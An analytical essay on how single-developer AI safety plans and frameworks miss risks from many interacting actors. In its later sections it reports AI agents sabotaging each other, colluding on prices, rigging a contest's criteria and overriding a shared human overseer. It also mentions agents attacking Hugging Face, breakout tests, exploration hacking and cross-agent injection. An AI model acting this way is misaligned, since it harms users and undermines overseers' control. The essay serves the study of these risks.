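# Single-developer safety plans and the AI risks that involve many actors

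## What is a safety plan, and how is research checked against it?

An end-to-end safety plan for artificial intelligence sets out the steps from today's AI systems to a safe outcome with much more capable ones. Some of the companies that train the most capable models ("frontier developers") have published such plans, and so have researchers who work for them. The plans are meant to guide a developer's choices about training, testing and release. People also use them to judge whether safety research covers what it should, by working out what research a plan depends on and looking for the parts that nobody is working on. Anyone who does this also adopts the plan's point of view. Many plans describe what one responsible developer should do with its own models, but some of the harms that worry researchers come from rivalry between developers, interactions between AI systems, slow changes across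 a whole society, or models that the developer does not control.

### Plans, safety cases and frameworks

For example, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for a system that performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. The plan addresses misuse, where a user deliberately turns the system to harm, and misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. To prevent misuse, DeepMind tests its models for dangerous capabilities and adds safeguards if it finds any. To address misalignment, it first tries to train a model that behaves well, then monitors and restricts the model anyway, as a firm would an untrusted insider. The plan is not fully end-to-end,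 because it leaves the novel risks of superintelligence for later work.

A safety case is narrower. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe in a given setting. Safety engineers used the technique long before AI developers took an interest in it, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and sketch one for an imaginary model. The scope is a model with a trillion parameters that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is a chance of less than one in ten million per year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried, because it falls short of a set of capability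 "red lines". The evidence comes from test results, expert consultation and reports by outside testers. The sketch is meant to show how a case is structured, and Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be sound. The burden of proof probably matters more than the structure, since reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

AI developers are only beginning to work this way. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" but said it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company had introduced them as a process by November.

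A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards for its own models. It consists mostly of if-then commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon, the developer adds stronger security and monitoring. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises version 2 of one such framework, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI tracks capabilities in three domains (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), and if a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company must halt further development until its safeguards meet a matching standard. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting this version after its Astra model neared the Critical level for cyber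 capabilities.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies, also called frameworks, in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of them. California has since made a framework compulsory for the largest developers. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, SB 53, these are developers that use extremely large amounts of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A framework applies to every frontier model a company trains, whereas a safety case concerns one system. As Buhl and colleagues point out, a safety case must explain why following the framework makes the system safe enough, not just show that the developer followed it.

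Safety plans, safety cases and frameworks usually cover a single developer. That developer operates in a multipolar world, where several developers, states or AI systems hold real power and none of them controls the rest. Sixteen AI developers from several countries signed the safety commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit, and Bengio and colleagues attribute 64.5% of that year's notable models to the United States and 24.2% to China. One company's safety case can be sound without addressing what happens when its model interacts with other developers' models.

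### From a plan to a list of gaps

A coverage audit is a check of which needed areas of safety research people are working on and which they are not. The auditor needs a list of what is needed before the check can start. In a plan-anchored audit that list comes from a safety plan or a safety case, and the work goes like this:

1. Take the plan's steps. One step in DeepMind's plan is to prevent severe harm by a model that training has failed to align.
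2. List the research that each step needs. For this one, the auditor might write down monitors that can spot harmful actions, ways to limit what the model can reach, and stress tests of both.
3. Match existing work to the list. Papers, research teams and grants all count as work.
4. Report the items with nothing next to them as gaps.

Steps 2 and 3 take more judgement than they seem to. An auditor could list "monitoring" as one item or split it into six, and auditors might disagree about whether a single workshop paper makes an area active. Two careful people could therefore find different gaps in the same plan.

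The method is still very useful. Left to themselves, researchers tend to choose problems that are elegant or easy to test, and a plan gives them another basis for choosing. It also ties research to decisions. A developer that must soon decide whether to release a model, and that expects to argue that the model is too weak to do serious harm, needs tests that bring out everything the model can do. If those tests do not exist, the developer is responsible for getting them built before it decides.

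A plan also yields a finite list of problems that people can divide up, whereas a goal as broad as "make AI safe" is harder to divide. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, breaks a broad safety claim into smaller problems that different people can work on in parallel. One of the team's subjects is debate, a training method in which AI systems argue over a question under rules meant to make honesty the winning strategy. To claim that debate has made a model honest, a developer has to rule out "exploration hacking", where a model avoids trying certain behaviours during training so that training cannot reinforce them. Someone can work on exploration hacking without waiting for the rest of the argument to be finished.

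### Twenty research areas

Checking research against a safety plan can miss neglected areas outside the plan. Suppose the field has 20 areas of needed research. A plan calls for 12 of them, and people are working on 9 of those 12. Of the 8 areas outside the plan, people are working on only 2.

| | Active | No active work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas the plan calls for | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Areas outside the plan | 2 | 6 | 8 |
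| Whole field | 11 | 9 | 20 |

The auditor sees only the top row and computes:

plan coverage = active areas in the plan ÷ all areas in the plan = 9 ÷ 12 = 75%

Someone with all 20 areas in view would compute:

field coverage = active areas in the field ÷ all areas in the field = 11 ÷ 20 = 55%

The auditor reports three gaps. There are nine, and the other six were never on the list.

Field coverage is a weighted average of coverage inside and outside the plan. Here the plan contains 60% of the areas, so field coverage is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 25% = 55%. The auditor knows only the 75% figure. Anywhere from none to all of the 8 outside areas could be active, so field coverage could be anywhere from 9 ÷ 20 (45%) to 17 ÷ 20 (85%). A plan-anchored audit therefore overstates field coverage only if areas outside the plan are more neglected than areas inside it. That seems likely if the same organisations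 write the plans and pay for much of the research, but it would have to be checked empirically.

Acting on the audit can widen the difference between plan coverage and field coverage. If a funder fills all three gaps, plan coverage reaches 100% and the next auditor finds nothing missing, but field coverage is only 14 ÷ 20, or 70%, and the same six areas are still idle. If money is tight, the funder might instead fill two of the gaps by moving researchers out of the two active areas that the plan leaves out. Plan coverage would then rise from 75% to 92% (11 ÷ 12), while field coverage would stay at 11 ÷ 20, or 55%.

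### Empty rows and missing rows

The three reported gaps are research areas that are on the list but have no work under them, while the other six are missing from the list entirely. Listing an area with no work puts pressure on people to fill the gap. A funder can call for proposals on it, a student can choose it for a thesis, and next year's auditor will check whether anything has changed. Nobody can do this for an unlisted area. A more diligent auditor doesn't help, because matching papers to areas more carefully only improves accuracy for the areas already on the list.

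*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, 2024) sorts 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into nine categories, then adds two more in which the companies had published nothing. Listing the empty categories lets readers see where published research is missing.

The auditor's list can also omit a risk that the plan mentions. Shah and colleagues explicitly put structural risks (harms from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems that fixing any one of them would not prevent) outside their scope, and they give reasons. But an auditor who makes the list by turning each of the plan's steps into a row will have no row for structural risks, so the list won't show that the plan excluded them. The auditor could repair much of this by adding the plan's stated exclusions to the bottom of the list, marking them as someone else's job, and then asking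 who is responsible for each.

### Where the figure of 20 comes from

55% is not necessarily the true figure, because someone had to choose the 20 areas, and that person also has a point of view. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the vocabulary of papers on AI safety and AI ethics. It finds words for concerns such as racial disparity, facial recognition and people's lack of recourse only in the ethics papers, and words for catastrophic risk or backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model, only in the safety papers. If one person from each community listed 20 areas, the lists would not match. Even one institution's list can change. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, but Bengio and colleagues left these out of the 2026 edition when they narrowed its focus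 to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They note the change openly, but someone who used each edition as an audit list would have lost several areas in a year.

Plans and frameworks change even faster. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. An auditor working from such a document should at least record which version they used.

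The percentages also depend on how the areas are divided. Splitting one idle area into three lowers field coverage from 11 ÷ 20 (55%) to 11 ÷ 22 (50%), even though nobody has stopped work on anything. They give every area equal weight, regardless of how much depends on it. A funder learns more from the names of the idle areas than from either ratio, and a longer list is better mainly because it names more areas.

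### How people do this in practice

No published audit seems to take a safety plan through all four steps and report a percentage, as the example does. Published counts of safety research tend to start from categories of research rather than from a plan. Delaney's is one such count. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made a larger one in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, with 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

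Work that does start from plans or safety cases is mostly informal. UK AISI has said that its early safety case sketches were meant to map uncertainties, open problems and current techniques, which amounts to the first two steps and part of the third. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says the fund deliberately favours areas the institute thinks the field underrates. This judgement about gaps may well be right, but it appears to rest on the team's sense of the field and not on a published count.

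Developers' own lists can be looser. *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, from Anthropic, began with a request to the company's alignment researchers for problems they thought important. The compilers sorted the answers into broad categories and warned that the result was not comprehensive. This is a sensible way to write a list of suggestions, but it becomes risky when readers treat the list as a survey of the field, because it doesn't record which topics were rejected. If multi-agent safety (research on harms that arise when AI systems interact) were absent from such a list, an outsider could not tell whether it had been considered and rejected or had never come up.

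## For whom are the leading safety plans written?

The leading safety plans centre on a developer, real or invented, and consist mostly of steps it could take alone, such as changing how it trains a model, testing the model, protecting its trained parameters (the "weights") or delaying a release. The plans also discuss rival companies, governments and the public, sometimes at length. An auditor listing needed research should check what each plan expects these other actors to do, because research that only they could use is the easiest to omit.

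### Magma and everybody else

The imaginary AI company Magma comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), a story in which Magma trains a single model, "Alex", and AI systems end up taking over. Cotra deliberately left out countermeasures so that readers could see the danger before any discussion of what to do about it. In *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, her colleague Holden Karnofsky (2022) asked what Magma should do. He focused on Magma for simplicity and thought readers could mostly infer from its case what other companies should do. That seems fine for advice on training a model, but it works less well for problems between companies, where the right move for Magma depends on what the others are doing.

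Karnofsky separates the alignment problem from the deployment problem. The alignment problem is how to build AI systems that perform as intended, and so avoid a world run by misaligned AI. The deployment problem is how and when to build and deploy powerful AI without knowing how safe it will be or how close others are to deploying their own. Only the deployment problem involves other actors, so an auditor who starts from a plan for alignment alone leaves them out.

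To deal with deployment, Karnofsky gives Magma a partner, a hypothetical body he calls IAIA, which tracks AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. IAIA could be anything from a private non-profit to an international agency backed by a treaty. Until someone has an AI system that is both transformative and reliably aligned, IAIA monitors the companies while Magma works on alignment and security. During this period, Magma also explores deals with other companies to ease the pressure to race and shares evidence about which alignment methods work.

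Once Magma has such a system, the main worry is that someone less cautious will deploy a misaligned one. Magma and IAIA then use aligned AI for defence and deterrence, while Magma tries to keep its systems more capable than anyone else's. If that fails, IAIA may have to press governments to clamp down on AI development. Later, when the risk from misaligned AI is very low worldwide, many actors have advanced, aligned systems, and the main risks come from things like human misuse.

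The Magma essays are broader than their focus on one company suggests. A list of the research needed for Karnofsky's essay would include agreements between companies, monitoring and international enforcement. But the essay treats other developers mainly as dangers for Magma to contain, because they might deploy something misaligned. Harm that arises among several companies whose systems all do what their owners want belongs to the essay's last period, where the guidance is less specific and hard to turn into a research agenda. The aim in that period is a world in which people are more capable and care more about the good of all, and Karnofsky regards better governance as a task for the whole world rather than for Magma in particular.

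### One company's checklist

Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) replaces Magma with a real company, Anthropic, where Bowman was leading a technical safety research group. He listed the goals that Anthropic "or another similarly positioned AI developer" would have to reach for the arrival of broadly superhuman AI to go well. The list gave his own views and did not commit the company to anything, and he expected most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points. He also warned that his job had biased the list towards technical research.

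He divides the goals into chapters according to how capable Anthropic's best models are. "Preparation" has 19 goals and runs until AI could replace people in any job they can do remotely, which he calls transformative AI, or TAI. "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework" has 6 goals and covers the period when models have reached that level but are not dramatically superhuman. "Life after TAI" has no goals and begins when models are broadly superhuman.

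Perhaps two of those 25 goals are mainly about the world outside the company. One is to support efforts that build societal resilience, for example by hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Bowman thinks it very unlikely that the whole AI ecosystem will keep such risks under control indefinitely, so he wants Anthropic to put significant effort into helping governments strengthen outside defences. He also wants it to support governments and civil society in dealing with the upheaval that even beneficial AI could cause, for example in the labour market, because he thinks the company lacks the expertise, authority and legitimacy to act alone. The other goal concerns AI tools that help people and institutions make high-stakes decisions.

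This count understates how much competitors matter to the list. The first goal, and perhaps the chapter's top priority, is to stay close to the frontier, because Bowman thinks a company that falls behind loses most of its chance to contribute. Another goal is to protect algorithmic secrets, partly to preserve that position. He also wants Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to set norms for the industry, and he proposes a check he calls the LeCun Test, after the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The policy passes if another frontier developer could adopt a copy as binding, put someone in charge of it who thinks worries about AGI (artificial general intelligence) are mostly nonsense, and still behave safely, or at least fail in a way that everyone can see.

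This is a clever way to plan for a competitor whose sincerity you doubt. It tests whether a set of rules would hold up at each company separately. A policy could pass that test without addressing what happens when several companies that all follow it compete, or when their AI systems interact.

Bowman also proposes that Anthropic keep a small number of detailed draft safety cases for situations it might face, and rank technical safety work by how likely it is to feed into one of them. He applies this rule only to work done for the Responsible Scaling Policy, so Anthropic can still fund other research on other grounds. Within those limits, the rule is sensible for a company that can't study everything. But a study of how several companies' AI agents behave in the same market would rank near the bottom unless one of the draft cases depended on it, however much harm was at stake. Work on societal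 resilience is easier to justify under this rule, since Bowman points out that outside defences can also strengthen a safety case.

He explains that "Life after TAI" has no checklist items "because we hope not to have any". By then he expects governments and other organisations to be so involved in AI that Anthropic will rarely have to make the major decisions. If it still does, its main objective should be to help place those decisions with institutions with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them well. He acknowledges that some of these institutions may not exist yet.

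One published comment on the essay described this ending as solving alignment perfectly and then handing things to the government. The commenter wanted a clear exit plan, with an argument that the resulting situation would be acceptable, and noted that officials might well end up using the plans that people at AI companies are writing now. If so, the people who had passed on the hard questions would have to answer them after all. But a company that published a detailed programme for governing the world after superintelligence would reasonably alarm a lot of people. That is a reason not to blame Bowman for leaving this part out, though somebody still has to write it.

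### Harm without a single culprit

Google DeepMind's plan has a more clearly defined scope. Shah and colleagues sort harms into four areas by the kind of fix that would work, which depends largely on who, if anyone, has bad intent. The plan covers two of these areas.

| Risk area | What happens | Main driver | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm | The user is an adversary | Yes |
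| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | The AI is an adversary | Yes |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realising it | The real world is complex | No |
| Structural risks | Many parties interact and no single one is at fault | Incentives, culture and the like | No |

Structural risks are defined as harms that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. A developer's technical plan consists more or less of the last two, so the exclusion of structural risks from such a plan nearly follows from the definition.

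Shah and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out structural risks. These risks are a much bigger category, and each one often needs its own approach. They are also much harder for an AI developer to address, because the remedy is often a new norm or institution. Neither reason is that these risks are small. By contrast, Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes partly because they expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment. Even so, they list four ways to reduce mistakes: make the AI more capable, keep it out of situations with extreme stakes, verify that its actions are safe before it takes them, and release it in stages.

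The paper's summary gives no such list for structural risks. Shah and colleagues say much of their technical work will help anyway. Their example is that if developers learn to align a model to any training target they choose, governments can regulate models using fuzzy specifications. A regulator could, for instance, forbid models from helping sellers fix prices, without having to list every form of price-fixing. This would be a real contribution, but someone would still have to work out what the rule should be and whether it was working, and the plan doesn't cover that research.

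Shah and colleagues state that the table's four areas are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. An auditor who listed all four, including the two that the plan sets aside, could therefore still miss other areas of risk. The areas can also overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it steal its own weights, which would be both misalignment and misuse. Shah and colleagues would start with the defences against each and leave defences specific to the combination for future work.

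Definitions can also exclude a subject from a plan without readers noticing. Shah and colleagues explain in a footnote that they define misalignment so narrowly that most harms from failures of "multi-multi alignment", the problem of getting many AI systems to serve many people with different interests, count as structural. Other researchers have treated that problem as part of alignment, so someone who reads only that DeepMind's plan covers misalignment could easily assume that it covers multi-multi alignment too.

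The definition of misuse is similarly narrow, since it concerns a user who acts against the wishes of the system's developer. Most of the defences control access to the dangerous capabilities of DeepMind's own models. An exception is what Shah and colleagues call societal readiness. For example, using AI to patch vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure quickly makes that infrastructure safer no matter who built the attacker's model.

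Suppose work in both covered areas succeeded completely, so that every developer had an aligned model that criminals could not misuse. Zvi argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that strong competitive pressure would remain to give AI systems more and more autonomy and authority, because each step brings a local benefit. He was writing about OpenAI, but the argument applies just as well here. Shah and colleagues might not object, since they describe technical solutions as half of what is needed and want broad agreement on standards to keep competition from setting off a race to the bottom on safety.

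### Rules for one company's models

Frontier safety frameworks are narrower than these plans by design. METR compared three of them and found that all three companies intended to explore outside or board oversight and might revise their policies as they learned more about the risks.

OpenAI's documents from 2026 keep to the same unit. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how its practices match Californian and European Union law and keeps the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new framework applies to models that the company has deployed externally and, for risks from getting around oversight, to some that it uses internally. It defines a systemic risk as either a catastrophic risk under Californian law or a systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act's phrase is "general-purpose models with systemic risk", so the risk is a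 property of a model. An auditor who searched the framework for "systemic" and counted the results as coverage of structural risks would be mistaken.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by tightening network access, permissions and sandboxing (running models in isolated environments) across its research systems. In its September text on safety cases for training, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

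OpenAI's review process is demanding but almost entirely internal. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, a colleague of the people who wrote the case must write a dissent that looks for flaws in it, and the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody answers a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. Outsiders are involved mainly after a serious incident, when the company is to publish its findings and notify affected third parties quickly.

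OpenAI provides one exception to the focus on single models. In November, it described having teams of its strongest models try to break out of their isolation, including by communicating with agents they are not supposed to reach. This tests how AI systems interact, so a developer's own procedures now include some multi-agent safety. The test was part of the rebuilding after Hugging Face, and it concerns agents inside OpenAI's own research systems.

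### Where companies write about each other

OpenAI writes about other developers mostly in texts for a different audience than that of these technical documents. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that no company, industry or government could meet the challenge alone, and asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. In another post, covered in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI called for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems, where everyone would gain from restraint but nobody wants to go first.

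The most ambitious proposal came in December. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want shared standards to limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a set limit. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand. They leave open how anyone would enforce the limits.

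The proposal also creates research needs that a reader of the September guidelines would not think to list. OpenAI suggests basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Industry-wide limits therefore require safety research to find a better common measure.

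Some plans cover many actors from the start. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and a large group of co-authors, addresses governments as well as companies and combines technical research with new governance mechanisms. An auditor who started from it would have rows for public institutions from the outset. Whether starting from a plan leaves out the areas that involve many actors therefore depends on the plan. Company documents are tempting starting points because they are detailed and the companies that wrote them can act on them.

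Nobody appears to have counted how many safety plans use the single-developer framing. The claim that it is common rests on prominent examples, most of them written by AI companies or people close to them. OpenAI's documents are not a representative sample of the industry, and other developers may define the scope of their plans differently. A count would also need a rule for mixed cases such as Karnofsky's essay, which sensible people could classify differently because it focuses on one company but also includes an international agency.

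### Four ways for an area to drop out

The simplest way to leave an area of risk out of a safety plan is to declare the exclusion, as DeepMind does with structural risks. An auditor who reads the scope section will find it. An exclusion that follows from a plan's criteria is harder to spot, because the authors never name what they leave out. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five tests for the capabilities the company tracks: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable".

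Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. It could pass the last of these tests because, although it is not instantaneous, it might be irremediable. It is less likely to count as "measurable". The bigger obstacle is that OpenAI applies the tests to a model's capabilities, and people losing control of the economy is not something a model can do in an evaluation. OpenAI does mention persuasion, but handles it outside the framework, through rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse, so an auditor who used only the framework would miss that risk too.

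In a handover, by contrast, the authors agree that the work needs doing and say who should do it. The auditor then has to check that the recipient exists, knows about the job and can pay for it. Bowman thinks outside organisations that everyone trusts should judge developers' safety cases, and he calls the lack of them the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic can't directly address. Anthropic can do little about it because the judges must be independent of the firms they judge. OpenAI names a vaguer recipient. In InfoCom's account, it holds that society should decide how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence, but society has no research budget or office to take on the task. A standards body would be a more definite recipient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set one up by early 2027, according to Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

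Authors can also leave an area to later AI systems. Bowman expects automated researchers at about human level to do much of the work of aligning superhuman ones, and thinks automated systems will be better placed to address whatever safety problems remain after that. Shah and colleagues say that AI may have to take on more safety tasks if progress speeds up sharply. This may be right, but it makes an audit very hard, because a row labelled "automated safety research" could contain almost anything. According to the summary of Cotra's October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, AI companies describe redirecting resources to alignment and security as their strategy, but none has committed to a particular share of its AI labour. Even a generous share might not reach the missing areas, because a company that chose its automated researchers' tasks to support its own safety cases would only get through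 the same list much faster.

The hardest omission to notice comes from the scope of a safety case, which covers one system "in a given context", as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* puts it. Buhl and colleagues ask frontier developers to explain why their own systems are safe enough, but define developers to exclude firms that build products on those systems. OpenAI's September guidelines are even narrower. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company.

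A careful author could describe a safety case's context as a world full of other companies' AI agents. But they would have to guess how those agents behave, since they can't test most of them, and a reviewer might reasonably prefer a smaller claim with better evidence. The smaller claim omits interactions with those agents without explicitly excluding them, assigning them to someone else or deferring them, so an auditor will find no sentence to flag. If ten developers each wrote a safety case for their one system, nobody would be responsible for arguing that any of the 45 pairs of systems is safe.

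## Can AI systems that are each safe be dangerous together?

Those 45 pairs matter only if two systems that are safe on their own can be dangerous together. For example, suppose a company runs 500 purchasing agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and lets each one spend up to $100 without approval. If they all take the same $100 offer, each agent has kept to its limit, but together they have spent $50,000 that no one approved.

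The company can fix this by making the agents draw on a shared budget. But suppose the agents belong to 500 different people, and they all put $100 into the same thinly traded share. The price jumps, then falls when they sell. Every agent did what its owner told it to do, and nobody can set a shared budget for all of them.

A property is compositional if a group has it whenever all of its members do. Spending less than $100 isn't compositional, because members who each spend less than $100 can spend more than that together. Some important safety properties may not be compositional either. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a smart electricity grid where trading agents follow one another and make the market volatile. The grid is hypothetical, so it shows only that such failures are possible. Experiments with real models give a better idea of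 how they happen.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Much of the research in this area builds on *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and many co-authors. It distinguishes three failure modes by what the agents are trying to achieve. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to reach it together. In conflict, their goals differ and they do damage pursuing them. In collusion, they cooperate at the expense of someone else, such as customers or the people overseeing them. All three appear in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which describes experiments on groups of Claude models.

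In the miscoordination experiment, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but facts known only to individual agents should have led them to the right one. Anthropic ran the experiment 400 times per model. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance.

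In the conflict experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of one model the job of rewriting the same piece of software, each in a different programming language. The copies didn't know about each other at first. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began sabotaging each other's work and locking each other out. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of their episodes, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

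Even the truces were not always what the users wanted. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest over whose version of the software performed best, and the losers abandoned their assigned task. The agent working in the language Rust had looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own version.

Conflict can also arise over a shared resource. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

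To study collusion, Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, with each agent trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

An agent willing to sabotage strangers was arguably never safe. If "safe" means safe alongside any other agents, then systems that are each safe can't be dangerous together, but testing a model alone can't verify that it is safe. Such an agent would pass a test in which it rewrites software by itself, because it would have nobody to sabotage.

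All of these agents were Claude models, often in nearly identical situations, and they tended to behave alike. When 30 of them started building a game at the same moment, 18 gave their code branch the same name. Anthropic expects agents to vary more in the real world, though still less than people would. This similarity makes the 500 purchases in the opening example more plausible, because if one agent makes a bad decision, others like it probably will too.

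Hammond and colleagues also name seven risk factors that can contribute to these failures. The examples below are illustrations and don't come from their work.

| Risk factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | A buyer's agent can't check what a seller's agent claims, so it rejects a deal that would suit both |
| Network effects | One widely used agent starts giving wrong figures, and hundreds of others pass them on |
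| Selection pressures | Customers keep the negotiating agents that win most often, and those are the ones that bluff |
| Destabilising dynamics | Trading agents sell because a price is falling, which makes it fall further |
| Commitment problems | Two agents would gain from a truce, but neither can show that it will keep its word |
| Emergent agency | Agents that each know one part of a job can together do something none could do alone |
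| Multi-agent security | An attacker takes over one agent and uses its messages to give orders to the rest |

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) call the last example cross-agent injection. They say that evaluations of single agents cannot predict dynamics like these.

### High-stakes games

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested whether models choose what is best for everyone involved when the stakes are high. They started with 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of AI risks, and had GPT-5.1 pick out the 604 that involve several parties acting strategically. GPT-5.1 then wrote scenarios based on six standard two-player games and filtered them for realism and correct structure, leaving 1,535 scenarios.

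In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma because each side does better by rejecting limits, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both accepted them.

Across 15 models, agents failed to choose the socially best action in 39% of cases, but models differed widely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the cooperative action 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. Almost every model scored 100% on the few scenarios where the two sides' interests did not conflict, so the failures probably weren't caused by a basic misunderstanding of the task. Changing the rules improved results by up to 31%, and mediation worked best.

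The 39% is not a forecast of how often real negotiations will fail, because most of the scenarios are meant to make cooperation difficult and each model makes a single choice in writing. Developers have since released newer models. The benchmark also relies heavily on GPT-5.1's judgement, although two people who independently sorted 30 of the scenarios by game agreed on 26.

Calling every such answer a "failure" is also debatable, because a model that tells the minister to press ahead may be serving its user faithfully. In the weapons scenario, Claude 4.5 Opus chose limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. If two rival ministers each followed a different model's advice, the one who followed Claude's would get the outcome described in the scenario as by far the worst. Training a model to cooperate therefore works much better if other developers train theirs to cooperate too.

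### Two agents and one off switch

A corrigible agent lets people oversee it, correct it and shut it down. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved that agents that are each corrigible alone can fail to be corrigible as a group.

In their model, an agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to decide. The human knows how much the action is really worth but sometimes chooses badly. The agent has only an estimate, a bell curve with average μ and spread σ. It prefers to wait if

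|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ 2β

where β measures how error-prone the human is. An uncertain agent gains more from the human's knowledge, so it waits. An agent that is confident in its estimate, or thinks the human unreliable, is more likely to go ahead without asking.

Agrawal and colleagues give the example of two agents that each control an advertising campaign and answer to the same marketing manager. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 if it runs alone, and the other's to lose 0.48. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5, so either agent would wait if the other were switched off. Waiting is worth 0.49, only slightly more than the 0.48 from acting.

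Let u₁ and u₂ be what the two campaigns would earn on their own. If both run, the firm splits its budget 40/60 and earns 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Once the second agent has launched its campaign, what matters to the first agent is how much its own launch would add:

(0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂

It expects this to be 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.384. The variance (σ²) has dropped from 1 to 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, which lowers the limit from 0.5 to 0.16. Since 0.384 is above 0.16, the first agent launches without asking. If it does, the second agent has the same reason to act. Both overriding the manager is the only pair of definite choices that neither agent would change on its own. Each does so to avoid the risk that the manager will run only the other's campaign.

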